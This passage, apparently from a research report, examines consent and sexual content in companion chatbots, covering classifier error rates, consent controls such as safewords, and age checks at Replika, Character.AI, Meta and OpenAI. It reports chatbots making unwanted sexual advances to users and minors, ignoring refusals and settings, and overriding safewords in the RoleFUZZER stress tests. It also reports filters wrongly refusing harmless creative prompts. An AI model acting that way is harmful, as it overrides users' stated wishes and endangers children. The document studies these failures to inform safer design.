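The models did worse on the 465 harmless conversations. The share they wrongly flagged ranged from 3 percent for a small Qwen model to 90 percent for Mistral Medium 3. Some models labelled a dramatic roleplay about escaping from a violent group as physical aggression. The Qwen model raised few false alarms partly because it missed real harm, since its overall accuracy was only 53 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a better balance, wrongly flagging 9 percent of the harmless conversations.

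Ren and colleagues chose conversations that at least four of six screening models had already flagged. These cases were unusually hard, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary chats. The human annotator also revised the labels after consulting the models' predictions, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

Liao and colleagues tested CompanionGuard and six other systems on 857 excerpts from simulated conversations. The scores below are for the sexual misconduct category. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases caught, on a scale from 0 to 100:

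| System | F1 for sexual misconduct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.2 |
| CompanionGuard | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 |

Six of the seven classifiers had received a description of the category, or at least the category list. The exception was Qwen3Guard, which uses a fixed template. Mentioning unwanted advances in a policy is evidently not enough to make a classifier good at finding them. The ranking is less certain than the decimal places make it look, because the 528 harmful excerpts were spread over 13 categories.

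Across all categories, the published scores imply that CompanionGuard caught 390 of the 528 harmful excerpts and wrongly flagged 89 of the 329 safe ones. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 498 but wrongly flagged 241. A company that cared only about misses would prefer Luna, but it would then block most harmless replies to a difficult conversation.

If CompanionGuard had the same error rates on the million sexual messages in the earlier example, only about 5 percent of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because the safe excerpts used to test it came from conversations that were about to turn harmful. Those excerpts are still a useful test, since a filter for unwanted advances has to distinguish the last acceptable message from the first unacceptable one.

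Training on the point where a conversation turns harmful reduced false flags. For CompanionGuard, the researchers ended each harmful example at the first bad reply and used the conversation before it as a safe example. CompanionGuard wrongly flagged 27.1 percent of the safe excerpts, compared with 45.9 percent for a variant trained on full conversations.

CompanionGuard did worse on real conversations than on simulated ones. Its F1 score for separating harmful from safe content was 77.5 on the simulated excerpts, 59.3 on Ren and colleagues' data and 42.0 on another collection of 1,391 real dialogues. Its accuracy on that last collection was 73.5 percent, while labeling everything safe would have given 69.8 percent.

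Long conversations are also difficult to judge. Liao and colleagues also had simulated users put pressure on ten chatbots and found harmful behaviour in 9.8 percent of one-reply conversations and 28.1 percent of seven-reply ones. In 84 percent of the harmful seven-reply conversations, the first reply was fine, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of the failures. The increase doesn't show that each reply became riskier, because a longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail. Seven replies is also far fewer than a companion chatbot would give someone who talked to it every day for a year.

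Classifiers can misjudge even direct complaints. In a study by Namvarpour and colleagues, almost a quarter of the app reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged were false alarms. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but its task was easier than filtering a live chat, because the reviewers were describing what had happened in their own words.

None of these tests measured whether a classifier can tell wanted sexual content from unwanted. A suitable test would use pairs of conversations that end in the same sexual message, which follows a request in one and a refusal in the other. A classifier that ignored the history would label both conversations in a pair the same way, so it would get exactly half of the conversations right.

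### When filters block the wrong things

Keyword filters make the crudest mistakes. Blocking the word "breast" stops questions about cancer screening, and blocking "rape" stops survivors from describing what happened to them. The Replika reviewer who couldn't mention a partly sexual problem without paying seems to have run into such a filter. Keyword filters also miss sexual advances that contain no listed word.

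Several classifiers make exceptions based on a message's purpose. OpenAI excludes sex education and wellness from its sexual category, and Liao and colleagues exclude educational and clinical discussion of sexual health. Neither exception mentions people describing an assault. Such an account isn't meant to arouse, so it should fall outside OpenAI's sexual category, but it could still trigger its violence category.

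*GLiGuard* found that its classifier sometimes flagged harmless conversation about romantic interest because it confused mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. But some of its apparent false alarms were debatable, since the test data labeled some questionable content as safe.

A filter can also block a refusal. OpenAI warns that a reply declining a harmful request may trigger a flag if it discusses the harm. A user's message, such as "stop touching me there", could trigger one too. If an input filter deleted that message, the chatbot would never receive the refusal and might carry on. An app should let objections through even when they contain sexual words.

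Current filters also misread creative work that isn't sexual. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, an OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts after its filter mistook them for cybersecurity violations. These examples don't show how often such mistakes happen in romantic roleplay.

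Some groups probably experience more of these errors than others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) reports that safety classifiers often flag too much content about marginalised groups. Such a filter might block a gay couple's kiss and allow a straight couple's, though the report doesn't give error rates for romantic content. It also says that recent research found excessive flagging in German. Llama Guard 4 is designed mainly for English, and Meta leaves it to developers to test other languages.

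OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation model may also be biased against some demographic groups. To reduce this bias, it trained an earlier version on 69,000 artificial examples, including pairs that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a blanket. The model's average score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI hasn't published a similar comparison for sexual content, so it isn't known whether the model flags some users' relationships more than others'.

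### What to do with a flagged message

Blocking is the simplest response. Many chatbots replace the blocked text with a standard apology, which spoils a scene the user wanted and can seem like a rebuke to someone who did nothing wrong. If the chatbot wrote the offending line, the app could discard it before the user sees it and generate another, though this takes extra time.

Redirecting a scene away from sex keeps the story going. For example, a chatbot playing an innkeeper could offer the traveller more soup instead of leading them upstairs. Users who didn't want sex might never notice, but those who did could find the chatbot evasive and wonder what they had done wrong.

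The app could also briefly ask the user, out of character, whether they want the scene to become sexual. This would settle many cases that a classifier can't. But the app shouldn't ask someone who has already said no or who may be a child, and asking too often would make romance feel mechanical.

Ending the scene makes sense after a clear refusal or when the user is a minor. Ending it over a vague suspicion would discard an evening's story with little benefit.

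These actions can have different thresholds because wrongly asking a question does less harm than wrongly ending the scene. Suppose a miss does 90 units of harm, wrongly asking does 2, wrongly blocking does 10 and wrongly ending the scene does 30. Asking is then better than doing nothing when the probability that the content is unwanted is above about 0.02, blocking when it is above 0.1 and ending the scene when it is above 0.25. The formula assumes that each action completely prevents the harm of a miss, which a question may not do. Still, it supports using mild responses when the evidence is weak and firm ones when it is strong.

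Companies also use flags to act against accounts, as OpenAI suggests for accounts that submit flagged content. This is reasonable if a user keeps requesting sexual scenes with children. But if the chatbot introduced the sexual content, a company that counts flags without checking who wrote each message could ban the user the chatbot harassed.

### The privacy cost of checking

Software that judges whether sexual content is wanted has to process some of people's most private conversations. A filter that uses context needs more of this data than one that checks single messages. It may need to know that the user refused sexual content last week, what relationship they chose to have with the chatbot, and how old they are. Together, these details could reveal a person's sexuality or health to anyone who gained access to them.

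Processing a conversation automatically is less intrusive than having an employee read it, but automatic filters still depend on human readers. Companies send uncertain cases to human reviewers, and people have to label examples before a classifier can learn from them. OpenAI trains its moderation model partly on real-world data with identifying details removed. Removing names may not be enough to anonymize an intimate chat, because a description of someone's job, illness and marriage could identify them to people they know.

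A company can reduce the risk by running the classifier itself instead of sending conversations to another firm. Llama Guard 4 fits on a single graphics processor, and Meta recommends an older, much smaller version for devices with limited power, which might allow some checks to run on the user's own phone. The company could also delete the text after checking it and keep only a short record that the user had declined sexual content. Replika users who already feared that the app was watching them would care a good deal whether the company told them about the checks beforehand.

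## Settings, limits and safewords that record a user's consent

An app can ask a user whether they want sexual content, rather than rely only on a filter to estimate it. It can save the answer, apply it to later conversations and let the user change it. Researchers who want companion chatbots to work this way have borrowed from affirmative consent, an idea that feminists developed to prevent sexual assault.

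### From campus campaigns to chatbots

*Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) traces the history of the idea that only a yes counts as consent. In the 1990s the Canadian Federation of Students ran a campaign called "No Means No". Critics objected that it made women responsible for refusing, which can be very hard, especially with someone they know. Antioch College in the United States had already adopted a rule in 1991 that required a yes and did not count silence as consent. A 2008 book by Jaclyn Friedman and Jessica Valenti made the slogan "yes means yes" popular, and California passed a law based on the standard in 2014.

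Im and colleagues applied the idea to social media and described five properties of affirmative consent. Each one suggests a control for a companion chatbot:

| Property | What it requires | A control that would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The user agrees freely and actually wants the content | Sexual content stays off until the user turns it on |
| Informed | The user knows what they are agreeing to | A plain description of the content beside the switch |
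| Specific | Agreeing to one thing doesn't mean agreeing to another | Separate choices for romance, explicit text and images, with a list of limits |
| Revertible | The user can withdraw at any time | A safeword and a stop button |
| Unburdensome | Refusing is never so tiring that the user gives in | A saved refusal that the user doesn't have to repeat |

Nguyen and Ruberg (2020), in *Challenges of Designing Consent*, compared the different ways three video games handle the player's consent. Strengers and colleagues (2021) drew on erotic play, where people have long experience of agreeing on limits beforehand and stopping quickly. They recommended five practices under the acronym TEASE: traffic lights, establishing an ongoing dialogue, aftercare (support after an intense scene), safewords, and explicit soft and hard limits. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) applied the five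 properties to voice assistants and matched each to a European data-protection rule.

Namvarpour and colleagues applied these ideas to companion chatbots. They argue that Replika's uninvited advances violated the voluntary and specific properties, and that users couldn't give informed consent if they didn't know how likely the chatbot was to start a sexual conversation. Their proposed remedies, which they did not build or test, include all five TEASE practices and a better memory for users' limits.

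A chatbot user's consent can be understood as permission given to the company that chose to put the chatbot in front of them and decides what it may send. Affirmative consent might otherwise seem not to apply here, because Im and colleagues write that their framework works best for dealings between people and less well when a person is dealing with an object.

### What happened to Replika's controls

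During the years that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, Replika users could downvote a message, tell the chatbot to stop, or choose a relationship such as friend, sibling or mentor. In 85 of the 800 harassment complaints, taken from app-store reviews, users said these controls had failed. Some had paid for the sibling or mentor setting and still received advances.

Some people who had chosen "romantic partner" also complained. They had expected some intimacy, but the chatbot was far more sexual than they wanted. The setting recorded that they wanted a romance, but apparently not how explicit it should be or how quickly it should become sexual.

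The paper doesn't break down the 85 complaints by control, and complaints alone can't show how often each control failed. Still, the controls had a common weakness. A downvote is feedback that may affect later replies, and a typed "stop" is more text for the model to process, but neither blocks the next message. The researchers call the result an "illusion of control" and worry that users come to accept discomfort as part of using the app.

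Replika still offers relationship settings. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sibling and mentor, and says each "sets the tone" of the chat. The romantic setting "opens the door to romantic conversations". In these descriptions, Replika doesn't promise that the friend setting keeps out sexual content, or distinguish romance from explicit content.

More recent complaints resemble the old ones. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts about companion chatbots, found that explicit refusals did not reliably stop sexual advances. One poster described bots that forced closeness and restrained the poster's character, so the poster sometimes had to edit the bot's message. Editing lets users regain control of the story, but only after reading the unwanted message and rewriting it.

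### Choices made before a conversation

The simplest control is an opt-in. The user turns on sexual content in a settings menu, and the app stores the choice, the date and the description the user saw. The switch needs to be outside the chat, because a companion that asks the user to turn it on is already making a sexual advance. If the request comes with a blurred photo, it is also an advertisement for the sexual content.

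An opt-in can fail because people click without reading. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) discusses a stricter standard, under which whoever asks for consent should be able to show that the person understood the important terms. A companion app could meet it by asking one question, such as whether the chatbot may now start a sexual scene by itself, and showing the explanation again to users who answer wrong. More than one or two questions would start to make consent burdensome, and people would guess the answers.

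A relationship mode is a broader setting. The user picks a friend or a partner, and the app stores the choice and applies it to every reply. Companies could define these modes more exactly than "casual" or "romantic". *Beyond Her* (2026) sorts companions' roles by the way they talk. It describes a supportive friend as offering reassurance and non-romantic care, and a romantic companion as flirting, expressing attachment and treating the relationship as exclusive. With definitions like these, a tester could set an app to "friend" and count the replies that flirt.

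A mode also fails if it applies to only part of the app. The language model might act like a brother while a separate feature sends a romantic selfie or a suggestive notification. The saved setting has to apply to every message the app sends the user, including scripted messages and sales offers.

Limits record consent in more detail. A hard limit is something the user never wants in a scene, and a soft limit is something they may want in some circumstances, so the chatbot should ask first. One user might make being tied up a hard limit and jealousy a soft one. The app stores each subject as a hard or soft limit. It must not treat unlisted subjects as permitted, because nobody can think of every possibility in advance.

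Limits are difficult to enforce because a scene can cross one without naming it. If a user has ruled out restraint, a character who pins theirs to a wall has crossed that limit, even if the word "tied" never appears. Software has to compare the meaning of each reply with the user's list of limits, and it will make mistakes. Putting the list in the model's instructions isn't enough. One poster in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* had a female character who was interested only in women, but a male character approached her romantically anyway. Another had specified a character's gender and pronouns, but the chatbot kept describing body parts that the character didn't have.

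### Signals during a scene

Settings record what a user expected to want, but people often find out what they don't want only once a scene is under way. Traffic light safewords let them react without a long explanation. According to the reference site Mythos, green means continue, yellow means ease off and red means stop. An app could show three buttons beside the chat and store the current colour and the time the user chose it.

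Red is easy to carry out, but yellow is not, because "ease off" could mean a slower pace, gentler language or a different subject. In the scene at the inn, a user who pressed yellow after the kiss might have been happy with the kiss but worried about going upstairs. The chatbot could go back one step and let the user write the next action. An app that starts at green and stays there treats silence as a yes, which affirmative consent rules out. Green should therefore cover only what the user has already agreed to.

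In a check-in, the app pauses the story, prompts the user to say whether to go further, and stores the answer with the step it applies to. *Computer-Mediated Consent to Sex* (2021), a study of people who use the dating app Tinder, suggests recorded consent that "times out" after a while, so that partners have to ask again. For a chatbot, this could mean that agreement to an explicit scene lasts only for that evening.

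The same study found that affirmative consent can be too direct about sex for many people. Frequent check-ins would make this worse. Asking after every tenth message would interrupt a 200-message evening 20 times, while asking only when the scene is about to become more intimate might take two or three questions. The company should also write the questions rather than leave the wording to the model, because a model playing an adoring husband may ask in a way that makes refusal feel unkind.

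### Why a safeword shouldn't depend on the language model

An app offers a safeword by letting the user choose a word and storing it. Namvarpour and colleagues call for a "foolproof" safeword, but a language model alone can't provide one. The model processes the safeword as part of a conversation in which characters may beg, bluff and change their minds, so it may treat the word as more dialogue and continue the scene.

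*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this situation, though in a fantasy adventure with no erotic content. Three language models each played Lord Malachar, an undead king who despises mortals. They had instructions never to break character, and to ease off immediately if the player used the safeword "lantern", asked to stop, felt uncomfortable or mentioned being under 18. Another model acted as the player in 240 conversations with each of the three, and each conversation lasted up to eight turns.

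Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it, overrode the player's safety signals in 58 and 62 percent of conversations, respectively. A response counted as a clear breach if, for example, it mocked the player for setting a boundary or treated the safeword as a weakness for the villain to exploit. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to make the opposite mistake and broke character in 73 percent of conversations, often when players tried to step outside the story. Breaking character would annoy a player who is enjoying the adventure, but it is a much better mistake than continuing a scene the player wants to leave.

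Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures, because the test software was searching for them. By the final round, 60 percent of its new conversations were variations on scenarios that had already gone badly. Another language model judged the results, although it agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Still, the percentages show that writing a safeword into a model's instructions does not guarantee that it will work.

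Ordinary code can handle the word more reliably:

1. When a message arrives, a small program compares it with the stored safeword before the language model receives anything.
2. If they match, the program cancels any reply in progress and marks the scene as ended.
3. The app shows a fixed message, written by the company, confirming that the scene is over.
4. The app removes the scene from the text it gives the model and keeps sexual content off until the user turns it back on.

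A safeword blocks every reply, so the program that enforces it only has to recognise one word and doesn't have to understand the conversation. By contrast, even the setting that turns off sexual content depends on a classifier to recognise such content in a reply.

A safeword can still fail in small ways. A user may misspell it or forget it when upset, so a stop button should do the same thing. Voice software may mishear it. The word may also come up by accident, as "lantern" might in a story about travellers in the dark, but the user can resume the scene within a few seconds.

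Most people will never set a safeword, so an app that offers one must still act on a plain "stop". Otherwise, users could be blamed for their own harassment because they didn't use a safeword.

### Remembering a refusal

A chatbot should continue to respect a user's refusal in later conversations. One Replika reviewer had told the chatbot that they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but it tried to talk dirty to them on the second day. Another reviewer complained that it learned nothing but their name.

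To remember a refusal, the app has to store what the user refused, when, and whether they meant it for one scene ("not tonight") or for good ("never do that again"). If the app relies on notes written by a model, those notes can leave out the refusal. A note that the user "talked about sex on Tuesday" is accurate, but it could lead the chatbot to bring the subject up again on Wednesday.

Namvarpour and colleagues point to a design called Memory Sandbox, which lets users view and control what a chatbot remembers. A user could correct an error or remove a limit they no longer want, but nobody else should be able to remove that limit. If the software drops a refusal because the user later seemed flirtatious, it replaces the user's stated wish with a guess. Developers of apps with many characters also have to decide whether a refusal given to one character applies to the others. Applying it to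 all of them is the safer default, since users shouldn't have to repeat a refusal to every new character.

Tests of companion chatbots rarely run long enough to check whether settings, limits and safewords keep working. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) evaluated a supervisory system called SHIELD on 100 prompts, 18 of them about consent and boundary violations. Each conversation lasted a single round, so the test couldn't show whether the chatbot would still respect a refusal ten messages later. A better test would set a limit one day, use a safeword the next, and check what the chatbot sends three days after that.

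### Whether the chatbot should be able to refuse

All of these controls record only the user's consent. On one view that is enough, because software that feels nothing has no interests that refusing would protect. This is a good argument about present-day chatbots if they do feel nothing. If a future system had experiences of its own, training it always to agree would be much harder to defend.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) lists ten text patterns for possible mistreatment of a chatbot under the heading of sexual coercion. They match phrases such as "erotic roleplay", "sexually explicit" and "be my girlfriend", whether or not the chatbot has refused anything. The patterns may be useful for finding conversations to read. But a count based on them alone would include adults who politely asked for a love scene, so it couldn't show how often users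 try to coerce a chatbot.

Other critics worry about the people the user will meet later. They argue that a chatbot partner that never refuses gives the user no practice in hearing "no" and may lead them to expect that people won't refuse either. The argument is most plausible for someone with little experience of relationships. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* raises it about teenagers, who may use companions to learn and rehearse intimacy.

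The usual reply is that people can tell fiction from life, and that many enjoy stories about things they would never do. People may also seek out compliant chatbots because they already dislike being refused. There is little evidence to settle the matter. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a paper in which Tranberg noted a lack of research on how users mistreat AI. Teenagers' posts can't show how the posters later treat a partner. An experiment could randomly assign adults to a character that sometimes declines or one that never does, then compare how they respond when a person turns them down.

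If people do learn about consent from chatbots, a teenager who says no to a scene five times and gets it anyway may conclude that a refusal is open to negotiation. Companies have reason to fix this whatever the experiment finds, because ignoring a refusal already harms the user.

Whether a chatbot that can decline answers the critics depends largely on how it declines. If the innkeeper says he isn't in the mood and the user can regenerate the reply until he agrees, the app has given the user practice in getting past a refusal, which is worse than no refusal at all. A character with simulated wishes can also use them against the user. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion she was going to wear a dress to a party, and he told her not to.

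The company can instead have the chatbot step out of character and decline as software. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, has a category for "boundary-maintaining" replies, in which a chatbot restates that it is artificial, turns down an unsuitable emotional role or directs the user to other people. A short out-of-character message that the service doesn't offer a certain scene would be similarly honest, because it doesn't pretend that anyone's feelings are involved or give the user a reluctant character to pressure.

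### Scenes of simulated non-consent

Scenes of simulated non-consent are the hardest case, because a character's refusal is part of what the user asked for. An app could ask the user to agree beforehand, as human partners do, by turning on this kind of scene separately, setting hard limits and choosing a safeword. A character's "no" would become part of the story only after those steps, and would return to its ordinary meaning when the scene ended.

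The default matters most to people who never wanted such a scene. One Character.AI user, quoted by Kieserman and colleagues, guessed that the characters had learned from "dubcon", fan fiction in which consent is dubious. If so, the model may reproduce that genre's conventions in stories whose users didn't choose it. A separate setting, off by default, would at least give the company a clear rule to enforce.

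Even a careful user has less protection with a chatbot than with a considerate human partner, who might notice that the user had gone quiet or started to cry. A chatbot that exchanges only text can't detect either. A user may also freeze, or feel silly using a safeword with a machine. The app could partly compensate by ending the scene after any out-of-character objection and pausing after a long silence. The app, rather than the model, should also handle the safeword, because the model's instructions in such a scene would contain the same conflict as Lord Malachar's.

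These controls wouldn't satisfy Mulert, who objects to simulated rape even when the user is safe and willing. Mulert's exception for couples who negotiate carefully wouldn't apply, because a user filling in a settings page isn't negotiating with anyone. Companies can reasonably accept or reject Mulert's objection, but neither choice gives a chatbot a reason to treat "no" as part of the story unless the user has asked for that.

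## How companies keep minors out of sexual conversations

Opt-ins, limits and safewords can make a sexual scene acceptable only if the user is an adult. Even if a 15-year-old turns on sexual content, lists hard limits, chooses a safeword and means every choice, the app should refuse the scene. To do that, the company has to know the user's age, which a teenager may have good reason to hide.

### Why a minor's request isn't enough

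A person's agreement usually matters because they understand what they are agreeing to and can look after their own interests. A 13-year-old may know every word in a sexual scene without understanding how it could affect them, or may go along with it to please a chatbot they are attached to. The company on the other side has adult staff who know far more about the product and may profit from the attachment. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) quotes the American Psychological Association's chief executive urging developers to be more protective of younger users.

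The rule is harder to defend for older teenagers. In many countries a 17-year-old can legally have sex with another 17-year-old, and turning 18 doesn't suddenly make anyone more mature. But a company can't assess each teenager's maturity, and someone who has to wait a year for erotic roleplay loses little. They would lose much more if the same rule kept them from asking about contraception or describing an assault, so companies shouldn't apply it to either.

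### Four ways to check a user's age

Companies have four main methods of age assurance, the general term for establishing a user's age:

| Method | What the user provides | Main errors | Privacy cost | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth | Misses minors who lie | Very low | Very easy |
| Age prediction | Nothing new, because software analyses how they use the account | Both kinds, especially on new accounts | Moderate, because the software analyses private activity | Harder, though a false birth date may help |
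| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | Both kinds, mostly near the age limit | High, because someone has to process an image of the user's face | Harder without an older person's help |
| Identity check | A passport or similar document, often with a selfie | Few wrong ages, but adults without documents fail | Highest, because it can link a legal name to sexual chats | Hardest, though a minor may borrow a document |

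Self-declaration only works if users are honest about their age, and minors have the most reason to lie. Age prediction is meant to identify those who do. OpenAI's software considers how old the account is, when the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they gave, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. These clues can only suggest a user's age. Someone who asks about algebra homework at four every weekday is probably a student, but could be a parent or a teacher.

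Software that estimates age from a face is least reliable for people near the age limit. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years a decade earlier. An error of three years is still enough for a 17-year-old to pass as 20. If a service requires an estimated age of 25, few minors get through, but it has to ask many adults in their early twenties for another form of proof. The institute also found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

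Companies can combine these methods so that fewer people face the most intrusive one. OpenAI first predicts a user's age, and adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says it defaults to the under-18 version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

### Minors treated as adults, and adults as minors

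The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, about 120,000 of every million teenage users would get the adult version.

OpenAI could reduce that number by treating more accounts whose users' ages are uncertain as belonging to minors, but it would then restrict more adults. The table shows how this might work for a service with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults. The 12 percent is the reported figure, and the other rates are invented.

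| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12,000 (12%) | 27,000 (3%) |
| Strict | 4,000 (4%) | 108,000 (12%) |

The strict setting protects 8,000 more minors and restricts 81,000 more adults, or about ten adults for each extra minor. It could still be the better choice, because adults who notice they've been mistaken for minors can correct this with a selfie, while minors who get the adult version have no reason to report the error.

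Comparing age-prediction systems also requires knowing which minors each error rate covers. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 minors give their real age and 200 register as adults. The company doesn't need software to identify the first 800. If it misses 12 percent of all the minors, those 120 must all be among the 200 who lied, so the software has missed 60 percent of the people it was meant to find. If the 12 percent covers only the minors who lied, the software has missed just 24 of them.

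### Failures at Replika, Meta and Character.AI

Children themselves have complained of sexual messages from chatbots. Of the 800 Replika reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, 21 came from people who identified themselves as minors. The real number was probably higher, because reviewers don't have to give their age and a child using an adult app may prefer not to. At least one young user had told Replika they were a minor, to no effect.

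Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document on acceptable chatbot behaviour allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though it forbade them to describe sexual acts to a child during roleplay. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples a mistake and removed them. Until then, the rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with a user identified as 13, so even perfect age checks would not have prevented such conversations.

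Character.AI's characters made sexual advances even to accounts registered with children's ages, according to a test published in September 2025. Adult researchers from two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, opened the accounts and spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters. They recorded 669 harmful interactions and classified 296 of them, about six an hour, as grooming or sexual exploitation.

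The groups campaign for stricter controls and chose the characters themselves, so an ordinary teenager might see far fewer advances. The test is still strong evidence that Character.AI's safeguards at the time were inadequate, because the researchers did not hide the supposed users' ages.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. The principles bar immersive romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy, as Fox News reported. Under the current version, the model "should not enable first-person sexual or violent roleplay", even if the scene is not graphic or explicit.

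If a 15-year-old were playing the traveller at the inn, this rule would apply well before the scene became sexual. The innkeeper could bring soup and tell stories about the road, but he shouldn't admire the traveller's eyes. A strict rule like this is easier to enforce than one that allows some flirting, because the model doesn't have to judge how much is too much. It also prevents the gradual increases in intimacy that make long scenes hard to control. However, teenagers lose a good deal of harmless fiction, including stories about first crushes and, because of the ban on violence, possibly scenes with sword fights.

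On August 18, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, which combines these rules with study tools and parental controls. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) notes that the company was facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users get it automatically if they say they are under 18 or if the age-prediction software estimates that they are. The chatbot isn't supposed to use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings.

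Those last rules go further than a filter for sexual content. A chatbot that tells a lonely 14-year-old it missed them hasn't said anything sexual, but it has started the kind of relationship that could become romantic. Teenagers also can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. A parent who links an account can set quiet hours and receive some safety alerts, but can't read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

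### How the teen mode did in tests

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the teen mode launched, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. OpenAI also released new models in early August, so the teen mode may not explain every difference between the two rounds.

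ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, one of the few advertised protections that worked. OpenAI's own rule also covers scenes that aren't explicit, so a chatbot could refuse explicit roleplay and still break the rule by flirting with a teenager.

The other results were worse. Despite the new rules, ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person. It also failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. The institute rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said parents wouldn't be able to tell how little had changed (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

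The most important result for sexual content concerned teenagers who register as adults. The institute's testers registered accounts this way and used them over many days, but none ever switched to the teen mode, even when some testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

Test accounts have short histories and may not resemble a real teenager's, so age prediction could work better in practice. But a user who says they are 13 has given about as clear a sign of their age as a system can get. Adults sometimes say such things as a joke or while playing a character, which is a reason to ask for proof of age before continuing. A November 2025 evaluation by the Family Online Safety Institute found similar problems in OpenAI's earlier parental controls, including weak age assurance and slow enforcement, TechRepublic reports.

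The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from the AI industry, including some companies whose products it reviews, and says it keeps full control of its findings. This review is harsh, so the funding probably did not soften it.

### What OpenAI's under-18 scores measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models it released that August, was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. The tests are based on some of the most difficult conversations from real use, including attempts to get inappropriate sexual content. In its general safety tests, OpenAI scores a model by the share of its replies that company policy doesn't prohibit. The under-18 score appears to work the same way but with stricter rules for teenagers, so a perfect score would be 1.

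GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.904 on under-18 sexual content, down from 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On that reading of the score, the model broke the rules in 96 of every 1,000 test replies, up from 16, or six times as often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the flagship GPT-6 model, Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content. But Luna is the smaller, cheaper model, and companies tend to give such models to people who don't pay, who probably include most teenagers.

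OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose and warns that the scores don't estimate how often failures happen in normal use, so the fall doesn't mean that one in ten replies to teenagers is sexual. It also cautions that scores from different reports may not be comparable, because the test conversations and the software that grades them change. If both models took the same version of the test, a sixfold increase in failures is still serious.

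A model could also score very well on the test by refusing every question about sex, including a 16-year-old's question about how contraception works. And the test assumes that the system already treats the user as under 18, so even a model with a perfect score would not help the testers whose accounts stayed in adult mode.

### Ending the chats altogether

Character.AI took a simpler approach and phased out chat for users under 18. In autumn 2025 it limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit in steps to zero by November 25. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users* reports that the company was responding to concerns from regulators, safety experts and parents, and that it planned a separate service for younger people.

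A teenager who is blocked from chatting with characters can't receive sexual messages from them. The company no longer has to judge whether each reply to a known minor is appropriate, which its filters had done badly. But teenagers also lost all the harmless school stories and adventures, and some lost a companion they had talked to every day. The gradual reduction gave them a little time to adjust.

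The ban makes age checks more important, because a 15-year-old who wants to keep a favourite character now has a strong reason to claim to be 18. The earlier advocacy test is also out of date, since accounts registered to children should no longer have open-ended chats. Researchers could learn more by registering as adults, writing as 14-year-olds would and measuring how long the service takes to identify the user as a likely minor.

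After the Reuters report, Meta also said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and limit which characters they could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. That August, a New Mexico court ordered the company to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots.

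### Adults who want sexual scenes about children

Age checks can't deal with adults who ask for sexual scenes about children, which are wrong whatever the user's age. OpenAI bans such scenes, even in fiction, and its *Build with child safety in mind* explains that the ban also applies to developers who use its models in their own products. Some countries' laws prohibit these scenes too.

A company that allows sexual fiction about children could put real children at risk, because a story might strengthen a user's sexual interest in children or help them rehearse what to say to a child. The argument for allowing it is that an invented child can't be hurt, and that a private story might equally keep someone from looking for real abuse material, in which case a ban could do harm. The company also can't check that the child is invented, since a user could base the character on a neighbour's daughter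 and change only her name.

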